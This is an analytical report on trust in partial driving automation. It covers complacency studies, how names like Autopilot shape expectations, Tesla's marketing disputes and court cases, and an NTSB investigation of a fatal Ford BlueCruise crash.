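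95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

After 20,000 miles without a dangerous failure, the driver can be fairly confident that the system fails no more than 3 times per 20,000 miles, or about once every 6,700 miles. But that record is still compatible with a system that fails every 7,000 miles, which would mean between one and two dangerous failures a year for someone who drives 12,000 miles.

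Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one per 265,000 miles, according to the company's benchmark. A system that failed once in 6,700 miles would have about 40 times as many if nobody supervised it and every failure injured someone. To show with 95% confidence that the system could match the human rate on its own, a driver would need nearly 800,000 miles without a failure, which would take 66 years at 12,000 miles a year. US roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so the same test for fatal failures would take about 300 million miles.

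The table shows how likely a driver is to have a clean record with each of three imaginary systems. Without supervision, all three would be more dangerous than the human benchmark.

| How often the system fails dangerously | Chance of 1,000 clean miles | Chance of 5,000 clean miles | Chance of 20,000 clean miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 5,000 miles | 82% | 37% | 2% |
| Once in 20,000 miles | 95% | 78% | 37% |
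| Once in 100,000 miles | 99% | 95% | 82% |

After 1,000 miles, most owners of even the worst system have had no trouble and can honestly recommend it to friends. More than a third of owners of the middle system still have had no trouble after 20,000 miles.

The calculation also overstates the evidence that the system is reliable, because it treats every mile as an equally good test. The owner of a Ford with BlueCruise can drive twenty thousand miles behind moving traffic without learning how it responds to a stationary car at 70 mph. For that hazard, *n* is the number of stationary cars the Ford has approached at that speed, which may well be zero. A software update can also change how the car behaves, which makes earlier miles less informative.

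The commuter is right that the next mile will almost certainly go well, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that nobody needs to watch the road.

### How attention changes over weeks of use

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes a study with MIT's AgeLab in which ten Massachusetts volunteers drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for a month. By the end, they were more than three times as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or adjusting the controls on the console, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS recalculated these figures after finding errors in how the researchers had coded the video. The second figure is probably so large because the drivers rarely let go at first.

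A later study followed 29 people for four weeks in 2017 Volvos and found that they ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist on than with it off (IIHS, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, 2024). Software updates during the study split the drivers into three groups. The first two groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight than in the first. The third group did not change much, but its members were already distracted more than 30% of the time.

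The same report describes 14 people who had never used partial automation and who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot. The researchers examined the seconds around each reminder to pay attention. In those seconds, the drivers looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more as the weeks passed. Reminders were 26% more frequent in the fourth week than in the first, but 64% fewer escalated into stronger warnings, because the drivers had learned how soon they had to respond. The analysis of where they looked covers only the seconds around reminders, so it doesn't measure how attentive they were during the rest of the drive.

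Drivers might also relax simply because they have got used to the car. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) found that drivers increasingly did unrelated tasks over six to eight weeks, whether or not they were using the automation. It suggested that they were becoming more comfortable multitasking in those particular vehicles. The automation also gave more warnings over time, which the foundation took as a sign that drivers were more relaxed about monitoring it.

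This explanation could account for some of the change in the ten Volvo drivers, whose figures compare only the beginning and end of the month. It is less of a problem for the study of 29 drivers, who were more distracted with Pilot Assist on than off in the same car. But those drivers chose when to switch it on, and if they did so mostly on easy stretches of road, they might have been more distracted there anyway.

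Drivers seem to consider the road when deciding whether to rely on automation. The foundation found that they used it less when driving was more demanding. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) found that 29 people in a simulator also used adaptive cruise control for less of the time in more complex traffic. Doing mental arithmetic did not significantly change how much they used it.

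Halin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi that found no significant difference in mental workload between manual driving and Level 2, so having too little to do may not explain why drivers look away. Vasta and Biondi suggest that workload may fall only for people with experience of automation, or after long drives. If so, short experiments with newcomers would miss the drivers most likely to stop watching.

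The length of drivers' glances away from the road matters as well as their number, because a driver can miss a whole sequence of events in one long look at a screen. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, analysed 290 times that drivers switched Autopilot off on the highway in non-critical situations. Drivers' glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on. The longest and most frequent were downwards or to the centre console for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels over 60 metres in that time. Drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for longer between these glances.

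### Watching the obstacle and hitting it anyway

Even a driver who keeps looking at the road may fail to step in. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 drivers in three experiments on a test track. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, later analysed two of these experiments in more detail. In those two experiments, 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle in their lane while looking at it.

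The 76 drivers sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a rural test road near Gothenburg. The car appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was controlling it. For half an hour, it followed another Volvo at up to 70 km/h without trouble. The lead car then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary inflatable car or rubbish bag about 60 metres ahead. The drivers had about three seconds to steer or brake, and their own car did neither and gave no warning.

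The drivers had good reason to know that they might have to act. All had received instructions about the system's limits, which listed objects in the lane as an example of when they would need to intervene, and 60 had received detailed classroom training. The obstacle had also been briefly visible as they came over a crest, eight seconds before the lead car moved. During the last two seconds before reaching it, all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road.

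None of the drivers who crashed braked, about half never steered, and about a third never put their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not help, since nine of the 30 under that rule crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. Eight of the 30 drivers who met the inflatable car hit it, almost the same proportion as for the bag, so the bag's harmlessness alone does not explain the crashes.

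Trust was much more closely related to whether drivers crashed. Afterwards, the drivers rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the situation, and all 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust. Drivers with low trust began steering about 1.9 seconds before reaching the obstacle, which is 37 metres away at 70 km/h. Those with high trust began about 1.1 seconds before, or 21 metres away. The two groups did not differ significantly in when they first looked surprised, so the trusting drivers seem to have noticed the obstacle just as early but waited longer to respond.

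Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay by what each group expected to see. An obstacle takes up more of the driver's view as the car approaches it. A driver who expects to do the braking acts when the obstacle grows faster than it should, but one who expects the automation to brake waits longer, because the car might still be about to slow down. By the time it is clear that the car won't brake, it may be too late. They cite an earlier study in which drivers whose adaptive cruise control failed without warning braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control.

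Inattention may still have contributed. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour, although they were looking at it in the final seconds. They may have been watching the scene without judging how quickly they were approaching objects.

The drivers rated their trust after the event, so crashing could have affected their answers. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association, not proof that trust caused the crashes. The setting was also artificial. There was no other traffic, and drivers who knew that two researchers were sitting behind them may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm. Because a person was really driving, the automation was smoother than many systems on sale in 2018 would have been. But a driver with months of good experience with a real system could have at least as much trust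 as these drivers developed in half an hour.

A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, supports the same conclusion. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later in hands-off Level 2 driving than in manual driving, and had less time left to avoid a collision. In manual driving, most drivers acted in anticipation of the hazard. The researchers found only an isolated difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, and suspect it was due to chance.

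Drivers can rely on automation too much by no longer watching the road, which a camera in the cabin can detect. They can also keep watching but leave the decisions to the car, and this doesn't show until they need to act.

### Owners who think they needn't watch

Some drivers say they are happy to leave the driving to the car. In 2021, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed 604 Americans who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems (*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, 2024). General Motors designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving on certain roads, while Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist required hands on the wheel.

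| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Text at least sometimes with the system on | 49% | 44% | 19% |
| Text at least sometimes with the system off | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| Think texting is safe with the system on | 60% | 32% | 14% |
| Think texting is safe with the system off | 2% | 3% | 2% |
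| Have had to step in suddenly when the car did something unexpected | 25% | 48% | 23% |

With the system off, hardly anyone in any group said it was safe to text while driving, so these drivers don't report a generally casual attitude to phones at the wheel. They think the automation changes what is safe, but Level 2 automation doesn't make texting safe.

Most drivers who were comfortable not watching were thinking of free-flowing traffic on motorway-type roads, where the systems work best, so to that extent they adjusted their trust to the conditions. But 43% of the Autopilot users in this group also felt comfortable on slow local roads.

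Unpleasant surprises don't seem to be enough to make drivers watch. Almost half of the Autopilot users had at some point needed to intervene suddenly, twice the share of ProPILOT Assist users, yet the Autopilot users were more than three times as likely to be comfortable not watching. The published totals don't show whether the same people gave both answers, so the drivers who had been surprised may have been the wary ones. It may also be that drivers are reassured when they deal with a problem successfully.

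The differences between the three groups are harder to interpret than the differences between driving with the system on and off. Super Cruise owners were older and mostly answered by phone, while Autopilot owners were younger and mostly answered online. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) suggests that the systems' design and marketing also contributed. Drivers who are comfortable with an activity don't necessarily do it, but many of these users said they did look away from the road. In the Super Cruise group, 54% reported looking away for more than a few seconds at least sometimes with the system on, compared with 12% with it off.

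### The MIT study in which drivers stayed vigilant

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a large study by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT, was much more reassuring. It concluded that drivers did not appear to trust Autopilot so much that they supervised it significantly less well. The drivers covered 34.8% of their miles on Autopilot. The researchers reviewed 18,928 occasions on which it was switched off and identified 8,729 "tricky situations", which posed some challenge for the driver. According to *MIT Study*, a post by Rei on the technology site Slashdot, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of these situations and responded promptly in another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were classed as "other", and there were no slow responses or missed hazards.

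This is good evidence that drivers often take over sensibly. They may have learned where Autopilot struggles, such as at a badly marked junction, and switched it off before reaching it. It is also consistent with the longer glances Morando and colleagues found, because a driver can look at a phone on an empty stretch and still be ready for a junction they know about.

The study is much weaker evidence about hazards that drivers don't see coming. The researchers started from the moments when Autopilot went off, so they could study only situations that ended in a handover. If a driver was reading a message while the car passed dangerously close to something and Autopilot stayed on, the incident would not be in the sample. The data also included no crashes, but over about 112,500 miles on Autopilot, the 3/*n* rule makes that compatible with a rate as high as one crash per 37,500 miles. That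 is seven times the rate of injury crashes in Waymo's human benchmark.

Edward Niedermeyer raised further objections in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. Many participants were Tesla owners recruited through forums, social networks and word of mouth. Such people may be unusually keen to make the technology look good, and they knew that cameras were recording them. Participants who borrowed MIT's cars had passed a driving-record check and received more training than an ordinary buyer. Niedermeyer admits that a personal dispute with Fridman affected his view of the work, but the objections about recruitment don't depend on that.

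Fridman and colleagues suggested that Autopilot's imperfections might have kept drivers alert, since people who had seen it make mistakes knew what to look for. If that is right, drivers may become less vigilant as the technology improves. Victor and colleagues call this the irony of automation: the better the system is, the less attention drivers pay and the less able they are to take over. The 3/*n* calculation may explain why. When a system fails every 50,000 miles instead of every hundred, most drivers go years without a reminder to watch.

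A more reliable system makes driving safer overall if the failure rate falls by a larger factor than drivers' chance of missing a failure rises. If failures become ten times rarer and drivers become three times as likely to miss one, there will be 70% fewer crashes from missed failures, even though each failure is more dangerous. A study of attention alone therefore can't establish that a system is unsafe, because crashes can decline while complacency grows.

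### Do confident drivers overrate their ability to step in?

Drivers who rate themselves above average might also expect to catch any mistake the car makes. Lee and Moray's operators tended to stay in manual control when they were confident in their ability to do the job by hand. Drivers' confidence that they can step in and correct a problem after looking away for ten minutes could have the opposite effect, because it makes handing control to the car seem less risky.

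Supervising also requires different abilities from driving. A good driver keeps track of traffic because they need to steer and brake, but a supervisor has to do so without that need, and then decide within a second or two whether the car has detected what they have seen. In the Gothenburg experiments, the obstacle came into full view about three seconds away. Even a skilled driver who spent the first two seconds on a phone would have had only about one second left to respond.

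Some evidence suggests that drivers misjudge their own ability to react. George and colleagues note that, in evaluations of commercial systems, drivers often did not understand how well they or the system could react. In Mueller and colleagues' survey, 57% of Super Cruise users and 49% of Autopilot users thought they could look away from the road for more than a few seconds "better" with the system on. They are right in the narrow sense that the car will stay in its lane while they look away, but they are no better at noticing what happens in the meantime.

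Drivers also get little feedback about how good they are at taking over. Someone who has done so successfully ten times in a row may feel sure of doing it again. But by the same reasoning as for clean miles, a driver who fails about one time in four could still have ten successes in a row. Most of those ten takeovers will also have been easy, such as when lane markings faded on a bend the driver could see coming. Few, if any, would have been like the case of the stationary car in Gothenburg.

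Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has blamed a different kind of overconfidence, which concerns drivers' knowledge of the car rather than their own skill. The Drive quotes him as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users, because of complacency and "thinking they know more about Autopilot than they do". Experienced users presumably drive most of the miles on Autopilot, so they would have most of the accidents even if experience made no difference. But his remark fits the gradual loss of attention in the IIHS studies.

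The link between overrated skill and misuse is still only a plausible guess, because none of these studies reports whether the drivers who rated their own skill most highly were the ones who looked away most. To find out, researchers would have to ask people how well they drive and how quickly they could take over, then record how they use the system over several months. They would also need to measure trust, because confident drivers who trust the car may behave quite differently from those who don't.

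When researchers asked the drivers in the Gothenburg crashes what they had expected, 95% said they had thought the car would act. Their mistake was to trust the car too much, which explains the crashes regardless of what they thought of their own driving.

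## Do product names and advertising raise trust above what the system can do?

Product names and advertising can raise trust above what a system can do, at least among people with little experience using it. Surveys and an experiment on a real road support this. There is weaker evidence that inflated expectations make people drive less safely, and researchers do not appear to have measured whether a car's marketing affects how often it crashes. Regulators and courts have acted anyway, most prominently over the names Tesla gave its systems.

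### What people infer from a name

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reported a telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 US drivers. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five Level 2 systems, chosen at random: Tesla's Autopilot, Audi and Acura's Traffic Jam Assist, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. They gave only the system's name, not the make of car or a description, and asked whether various activities would be safe while the system was running.

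According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with at most 33% for any other name. People were also more likely to think it safe to look at the scenery, read a book, text or talk on the phone with Autopilot. Six per cent thought they could safely take a nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. About 800 people answered for each name, so the 15-point gap on hands-free driving is too large to be due to chance.

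Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Yet people were most likely to approve of hands-free driving with a system that required hands on the wheel, and at least two-thirds did not approve of it with Super Cruise.

But Autopilot was already famous in 2018. Some people must have recognised it as Tesla's and drawn on news stories or on claims by Elon Musk, so Teoh's results reflect the product's reputation as well as the word. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion* describes a separate survey, in which 40% of 1,003 US drivers expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. That figure alone doesn't establish that the names were responsible, because some of the same people might expect as much from a system called Driving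 Assistant.

Most of Teoh's respondents had presumably never used the systems, and regular users don't show the same pattern. In the survey by Mueller and colleagues, Super Cruise users were much more likely than Autopilot users to think texting was safe with the system on. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that once people have used a system for a while, what it lets them do may matter more than its name.

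### One car with two names

Invented names are useful in experiments because they have no reputation. For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) had 90 people from the Washington, DC, area drive a 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise. None had driven a Level 2 car before. The researchers covered the logos and told half the participants that the system was called DriveAssist and the other half that it was called AutonoDrive.

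Each group learned about the system from a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road. The DriveAssist versions stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive versions stressed its abilities and how much work it would save. Both contained the same safety information and no false statements. But in the AutonoDrive video, the driver smiled with her hands behind her head, while in the DriveAssist video she kept them on her lap near the wheel. The AutonoDrive narrator also read the limitations quickly in a flat voice.

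Participants filled in a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles on a quiet motorway with the system on, and then filled in another.

| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the system needs visible lane lines (before driving) | 96% | 76% |
| Knew that it doesn't respond to vehicles alongside (after driving) | 84% | 44% |
| Knew that it doesn't respond to vehicles behind (after driving) | 89% | 69% |
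| Share of time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Share of time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it is | 11% | 42% |

All but two of the 90 participants understood that they had to watch the road throughout, but the AutonoDrive group still overestimated the car. Before the drive, they were more confident than the DriveAssist group that it would avoid a collision in all eight situations on the questionnaire, including one with a deer walking towards the lane. They were also more willing to eat, make phone calls and drive faster than usual with the system on. A driver who knows the rule but thinks the car would cope may see little harm in breaking it.

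Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they realise it is misleading, since 42% of the AutonoDrive group thought the name oversold the system. The group totals don't establish this, because those participants may have been the ones who judged the car correctly.

After an uneventful half-hour drive, the groups differed significantly on only three of the eight possible collisions. Some of the differences had shrunk because the DriveAssist group, which had received a sober description of the system, became more confident, not because either group became more realistic. The drive had much the same effect on the DriveAssist group as enthusiastic marketing. The share of that group who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight bend rose from 27% to 62%.

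Singer and Jenness changed the name, the wording, the pictures and the presenter's manner at the same time, so their results don't show how much the name contributed. Teoh varied only the name but measured only opinions. Together, the studies are good evidence that marketing as a whole raises expectations, and reasonable evidence that a name can do so by itself.

### Do higher expectations lead to worse driving?

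The AutonoDrive group kept their hands off the wheel for longer, but Super Cruise allows that. The end of the mapped road was a better test. There, the car beeped, flashed a red light on the steering wheel and handed back control without advance notice. Singer and Jenness found no significant difference between the groups in how many drivers took more than four seconds to take the wheel (p = 0.22). In the AutonoDrive group, 23% took more than five seconds, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist group.

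That analysis included fewer than 80 drivers, so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect. They also sat beside the drivers and told slow ones to take the wheel, which cut the longest times short. Some drivers may have waited because the expert next to them seemed unconcerned.

Singer and Jenness cite clearer evidence from a German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), who gave drivers an introduction designed to raise or lower their trust. Drivers in the high-trust group spent more time looking at another task and were less likely to step in when the car's behaviour was questionable. They also reacted more slowly and were more likely to crash when the car handed back control in an emergency. However, this was a Level 3 system, which allows drivers to look away, and the simulated crashes couldn't hurt anyone.

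False expectations can fade as drivers use a system. In a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems (2013), also described by Singer and Jenness, 51 people each read one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control. One was accurate, one left out the system's problems and one added problems that did not exist. Over three drives in six weeks, all three groups' beliefs became more accurate. The group that had not been told about the problems started with high trust but ended with the lowest trust of the three. A company that oversells a system may therefore eventually put its customers off using it, which would be disuse rather than misuse.

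Drivers can correct a false belief about the system only if something contradicts it. When 15 people used adaptive cruise control on ten real drives over two months, they tended to forget the limitations they had learned about but never encountered.

There is good evidence, including from the Gothenburg test track, that drivers who look away or wait for the car to act are more likely to crash when it fails. It is much harder to establish whether a name causes additional crashes. Suppose a name persuades an extra 15% of drivers that some dangerous habit is safe, a fifth of those drivers take up the habit, and the habit doubles their risk. The name would then change the behavior of 3% of drivers and increase crashes by about 3%. Even if researchers knew exactly how many crashes to expect without the name, they would need a sample of more than 4,000 crashes to distinguish that increase from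 chance. Makes of car also differ in their owners, the roads they are driven on and their warning systems, and any of these differences could easily hide an effect of that size. The lack of evidence that names cause crashes therefore doesn't show that they are harmless.

### Autonowashing

Liza Dixon, a researcher on driver assistance, coined the word "autonowashing" in a 2020 paper, *Autonowashing: The Greenwashing of Vehicle Automation*. Gizmodo Australia quotes her description of it as the gap between how media and marketing present vehicle automation and the technology's actual abilities and need for human supervision. According to PAVE's *Autonowashing* (2020), Dixon worried that misleading terms could cause over-reliance.

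Dixon's description covers marketing that is accurate about what a car can do but misleading about how much supervision it needs. A company can truthfully advertise that its car handles roundabouts, city streets and motorways, yet leave buyers thinking it does so without their help. The AutonoDrive material misled people only through what it emphasised.

A much cruder example is a 2016 Tesla video that showed a car driving with Autopilot on and told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the footage later turned out to be staged. Buyers may also hear exaggerated claims from salespeople. Singer and Jenness cite research in the Boston area in which car salespeople for six brands varied widely in how accurately they described driver assistance, and many gave wrong or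 inadequate information about safety-critical systems.

Dixon's concern about the effects of autonowashing depends on studies like those above, which support her more strongly on what people expect of the system than on how they behave.

### From Autopilot to Tesla Assisted Driving

Tesla introduced Autopilot in 2015 and began selling an option called Full Self-Driving Capability the following year. After the fatal crash in Williston, the NTSB board member Christopher Hart warned that the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to think they could stop paying attention altogether. The US safety regulator later criticised the name too in its investigation of the system.

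Musk has defended the name Autopilot by comparing the system to an aircraft's autopilot, which does need a crew to supervise it. But Teoh's survey suggests that many motorists, unlike pilots, who train for years, don't know what the system leaves to them.

In October 2020, Euro NCAP, the European car-safety testing programme, graded the assistance systems of ten cars and said the name "Autopilot" was inappropriate for Tesla's system because it was not fully automated. The Tesla Model 3 did very well on technical performance and emergency back-up, but its overall grade was only "moderate" because Euro NCAP also assessed how well each maker kept drivers informed and engaged. Under this method, a capable system can get a worse grade than a less capable one if drivers are more likely to misunderstand it.

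In 2024, Tesla renamed its more advanced product Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The added word correctly describes the driver's job, but the rest of the name suggests that the car needs no supervision. Singer and Jenness did not test this name, but their results give some reason to doubt that a correction is enough when the rest of the message is more exciting.

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability. An administrative judge found the marketing misleading, and in December 2025 the department, which licenses car makers and dealers, threatened to suspend Tesla's sales in California. It dropped the threat in early 2026. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla had by then taken "corrective action", including phasing out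 the Autopilot brand and specifying when Full Self-Driving needs a driver's supervision.

Tesla responded to the threatened suspension by saying that no customer had come forward to complain. The lack of complaints is relevant to whether buyers felt cheated, but it is weak evidence that they understood the system, because people who trust a car too much don't know it and have nothing to complain about until something goes wrong.

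Tesla dropped the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in Europe in October 2026 but still uses it in the United States. Dutch regulators had approved a more restricted version in April and emphasised that a car with the system "is not self-driving". Researchers could survey European buyers from before and after the name change to compare what people believed about nearly the same product under two names. Comparing European with American buyers would be less useful because the software also differs.

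Some California customers are also suing Tesla over claims about Full Self-Driving, but their case is about money rather than over-trust. They say they paid extra because Tesla's website claimed that every car it had sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October a federal appeals court stopped thousands of buyers from suing as a group, because they could not show that all of them had seen the claim. The court did not decide whether the claim was false. Researchers face a similar difficulty in linking advertising to crashes, since they rarely know what a particular driver saw or believed.

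### Benavides v. Tesla

Jurors heard about both a driver's expectations and Tesla's marketing in a case over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. According to Marquette Law School's account, he was calling an airline to book a flight when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

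Benavides's family and Angulo sued McGee and Tesla, and McGee settled. Before the trial, the judge ruled that a reasonable jury could find two faults in Autopilot's design. Tesla let drivers switch Autopilot on outside its operational design domain, including on the two-lane road where the crash happened, and arguably did too little to make sure they were paying attention.

If McGee ignored the car's warnings, he received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot only until he shifted into park and back into drive. He had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the journey that ended in the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

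The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's marketing had led McGee to expect too much. He testified that he felt Autopilot had "failed him", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict* (2025). In closing arguments, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer said that choosing the word "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The judge's pretrial opinion cited Musk's claims that Autopilot was safer than a human driver and that Teslas had "superhuman sensors".

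Tesla answered that the crash was entirely McGee's fault. He admitted looking for his phone instead of watching the road, and he was driving 62 mph in a 45 mph zone. He had reached that speed by pressing the accelerator, which Tesla said overrode Autopilot. Tesla instructed drivers to use the system only on divided highways with entry and exit ramps and no stop signs or cross traffic. The manual required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and the car had repeatedly warned McGee about his inattention.

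Tesla also denied that the car was defective, and said no car on sale in 2019, or at the time of the trial, would have prevented the crash. It called the argument for a longer lockout speculative, and said car makers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". After the trial, it added that the jury had been prejudiced by evidence about Musk's statements and by recovered data showing that Autopilot had planned a path straight through the couple.

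McGee's 23 strikeouts support Tesla's argument that he knew he had to pay attention, because a driver who had lost Autopilot 23 times could hardly think it needed no supervision. But they also mean that Tesla's warnings had failed 23 times to change his behavior, and that he could switch the system back on almost immediately.

The name may have led McGee to expect the car to save him if he didn't watch the road, even if he knew he was supposed to. Singer and Jenness's AutonoDrive group similarly understood the driver's role but overestimated the car's ability to avoid a collision. McGee's testimony fits this explanation, but he had killed someone and so had a motive to blame the car.

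In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts total compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. This was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision, and Tesla appealed.

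The appeal is partly about the size of the award. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Applied to Tesla's share, that limit would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that there should be no punitive damages, because the jury held the driver mainly responsible and Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, objects to holding companies liable for omitting safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber lists the case as pending.

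The jury could have found Tesla partly responsible without deciding that its marketing misled McGee, because both design faults would exist whatever the system was called. Marquette Law School expected Musk's statements to reach the jury through the punitive damages claim, which concerned how seriously Tesla had taken safety. The verdict is therefore better evidence of how jurors judge Tesla's conduct than of how a product name affects drivers.

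*Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that, before trial, Tesla settled a case over a fatal 2023 collision with a parked fire engine. Had the case gone ahead, a second jury might have had to examine the marketing more closely.

### Laws on what makers may call their systems

China tightened its rules on marketing after a crash on 29 March 2025 killed three people in a Xiaomi SU7 on an expressway in Anhui province. Xiaomi said the car was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on when it approached roadworks and warned of an obstacle. The driver took over, but the car hit a concrete barrier a few seconds later.

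In April, China's industry ministry called in car makers and told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do. It told them to call Level 2 systems "combined driver assistance" instead of using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving". The crash drew attention to the risk that such terms mislead drivers, but that may not be what happened in this case. Xiaomi's account contains no evidence that a name had misled the driver, who responded to the warning but had very little time.

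The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two marketing offences for companies. The government can reserve certain words and symbols for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving, and the first offence is using them to market any other vehicle to the public. In 2025, the government consulted on protecting terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless". The second offence is marketing a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself without a person monitoring it. The government plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

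A list of banned words is easy to enforce because an official only has to read the advertisement. But companies can invent new words, and the list doesn't cover pictures. The UK's offence of causing confusion could apply to a film of a driver with her hands behind her head, even if the narration is accurate and calls the system DriveAssist. Prosecutors would have to show that the film was likely to confuse people, and could use experiments like Singer and Jenness's as evidence.

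## What do the fatal crashes show?

The fatal crashes show that drivers using partial automation sometimes fail to react to a hazard that an attentive driver could have seen in time. Investigators usually blame over-reliance. They have good evidence that these drivers weren't watching properly, but weaker evidence that the automation caused this. Nobody has yet shown whether partial automation causes more crashes than it prevents.

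Investigators know an unusual amount about the two Ford BlueCruise crashes of early 2024, because the cars recorded where their drivers were looking.

### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

A 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston after visiting a friend in San Antonio. He had been on the road for about half an hour, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode for part of the trip, and was following the car's directions to a charging station. At 9:48 p.m., his Ford hit the back of a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane of a motorway. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, and the limit was 70 mph. The Honda's driver died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries.

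The Honda should have been easy to see. NTSB investigators found that the Ford's driver had a clear line of sight of 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. The weather was dry, street lamps lit the road, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Moments earlier, another driver had avoided the Honda with a quick lane change. Her car was at least five seconds ahead of the Ford, so it did not keep the Honda hidden until the last moment.

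The Ford twice warned its driver to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. Each warning meant he had looked away for at least five continuous seconds. In the last five seconds he alternated between the central screen and the road, looking at the screen for a total of 4 seconds and the road for 1 second. His longest look at the road in that time lasted 0.4 seconds, and his final one lasted 0.2 seconds. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds.

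Looks that short are rarely long enough for a driver to notice something unexpected. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people could spot an obvious hazard in less than half a second of video when half the clips contained one. When only 1% of the clips did, people missed 57% of the hazards. A quiet motorway at night is much more like the 1% case. Brief looks also make it hard to notice how quickly a stopped car is growing in the driver's view.

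The driver told police at the scene, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Two weeks later he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, though he might have glanced at the screen. He declined to speak to the NTSB.

The NTSB determined that the Ford's driver failed to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation system, and that over-reliance on BlueCruise led to the distraction. It also named two contributing factors: the Honda's position in the lane and the inability of the Ford's systems to detect and respond to the stationary car. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was probably above 0.3 grams per decilitre, nearly four times the Texas legal limit, which may be why he had stopped there.

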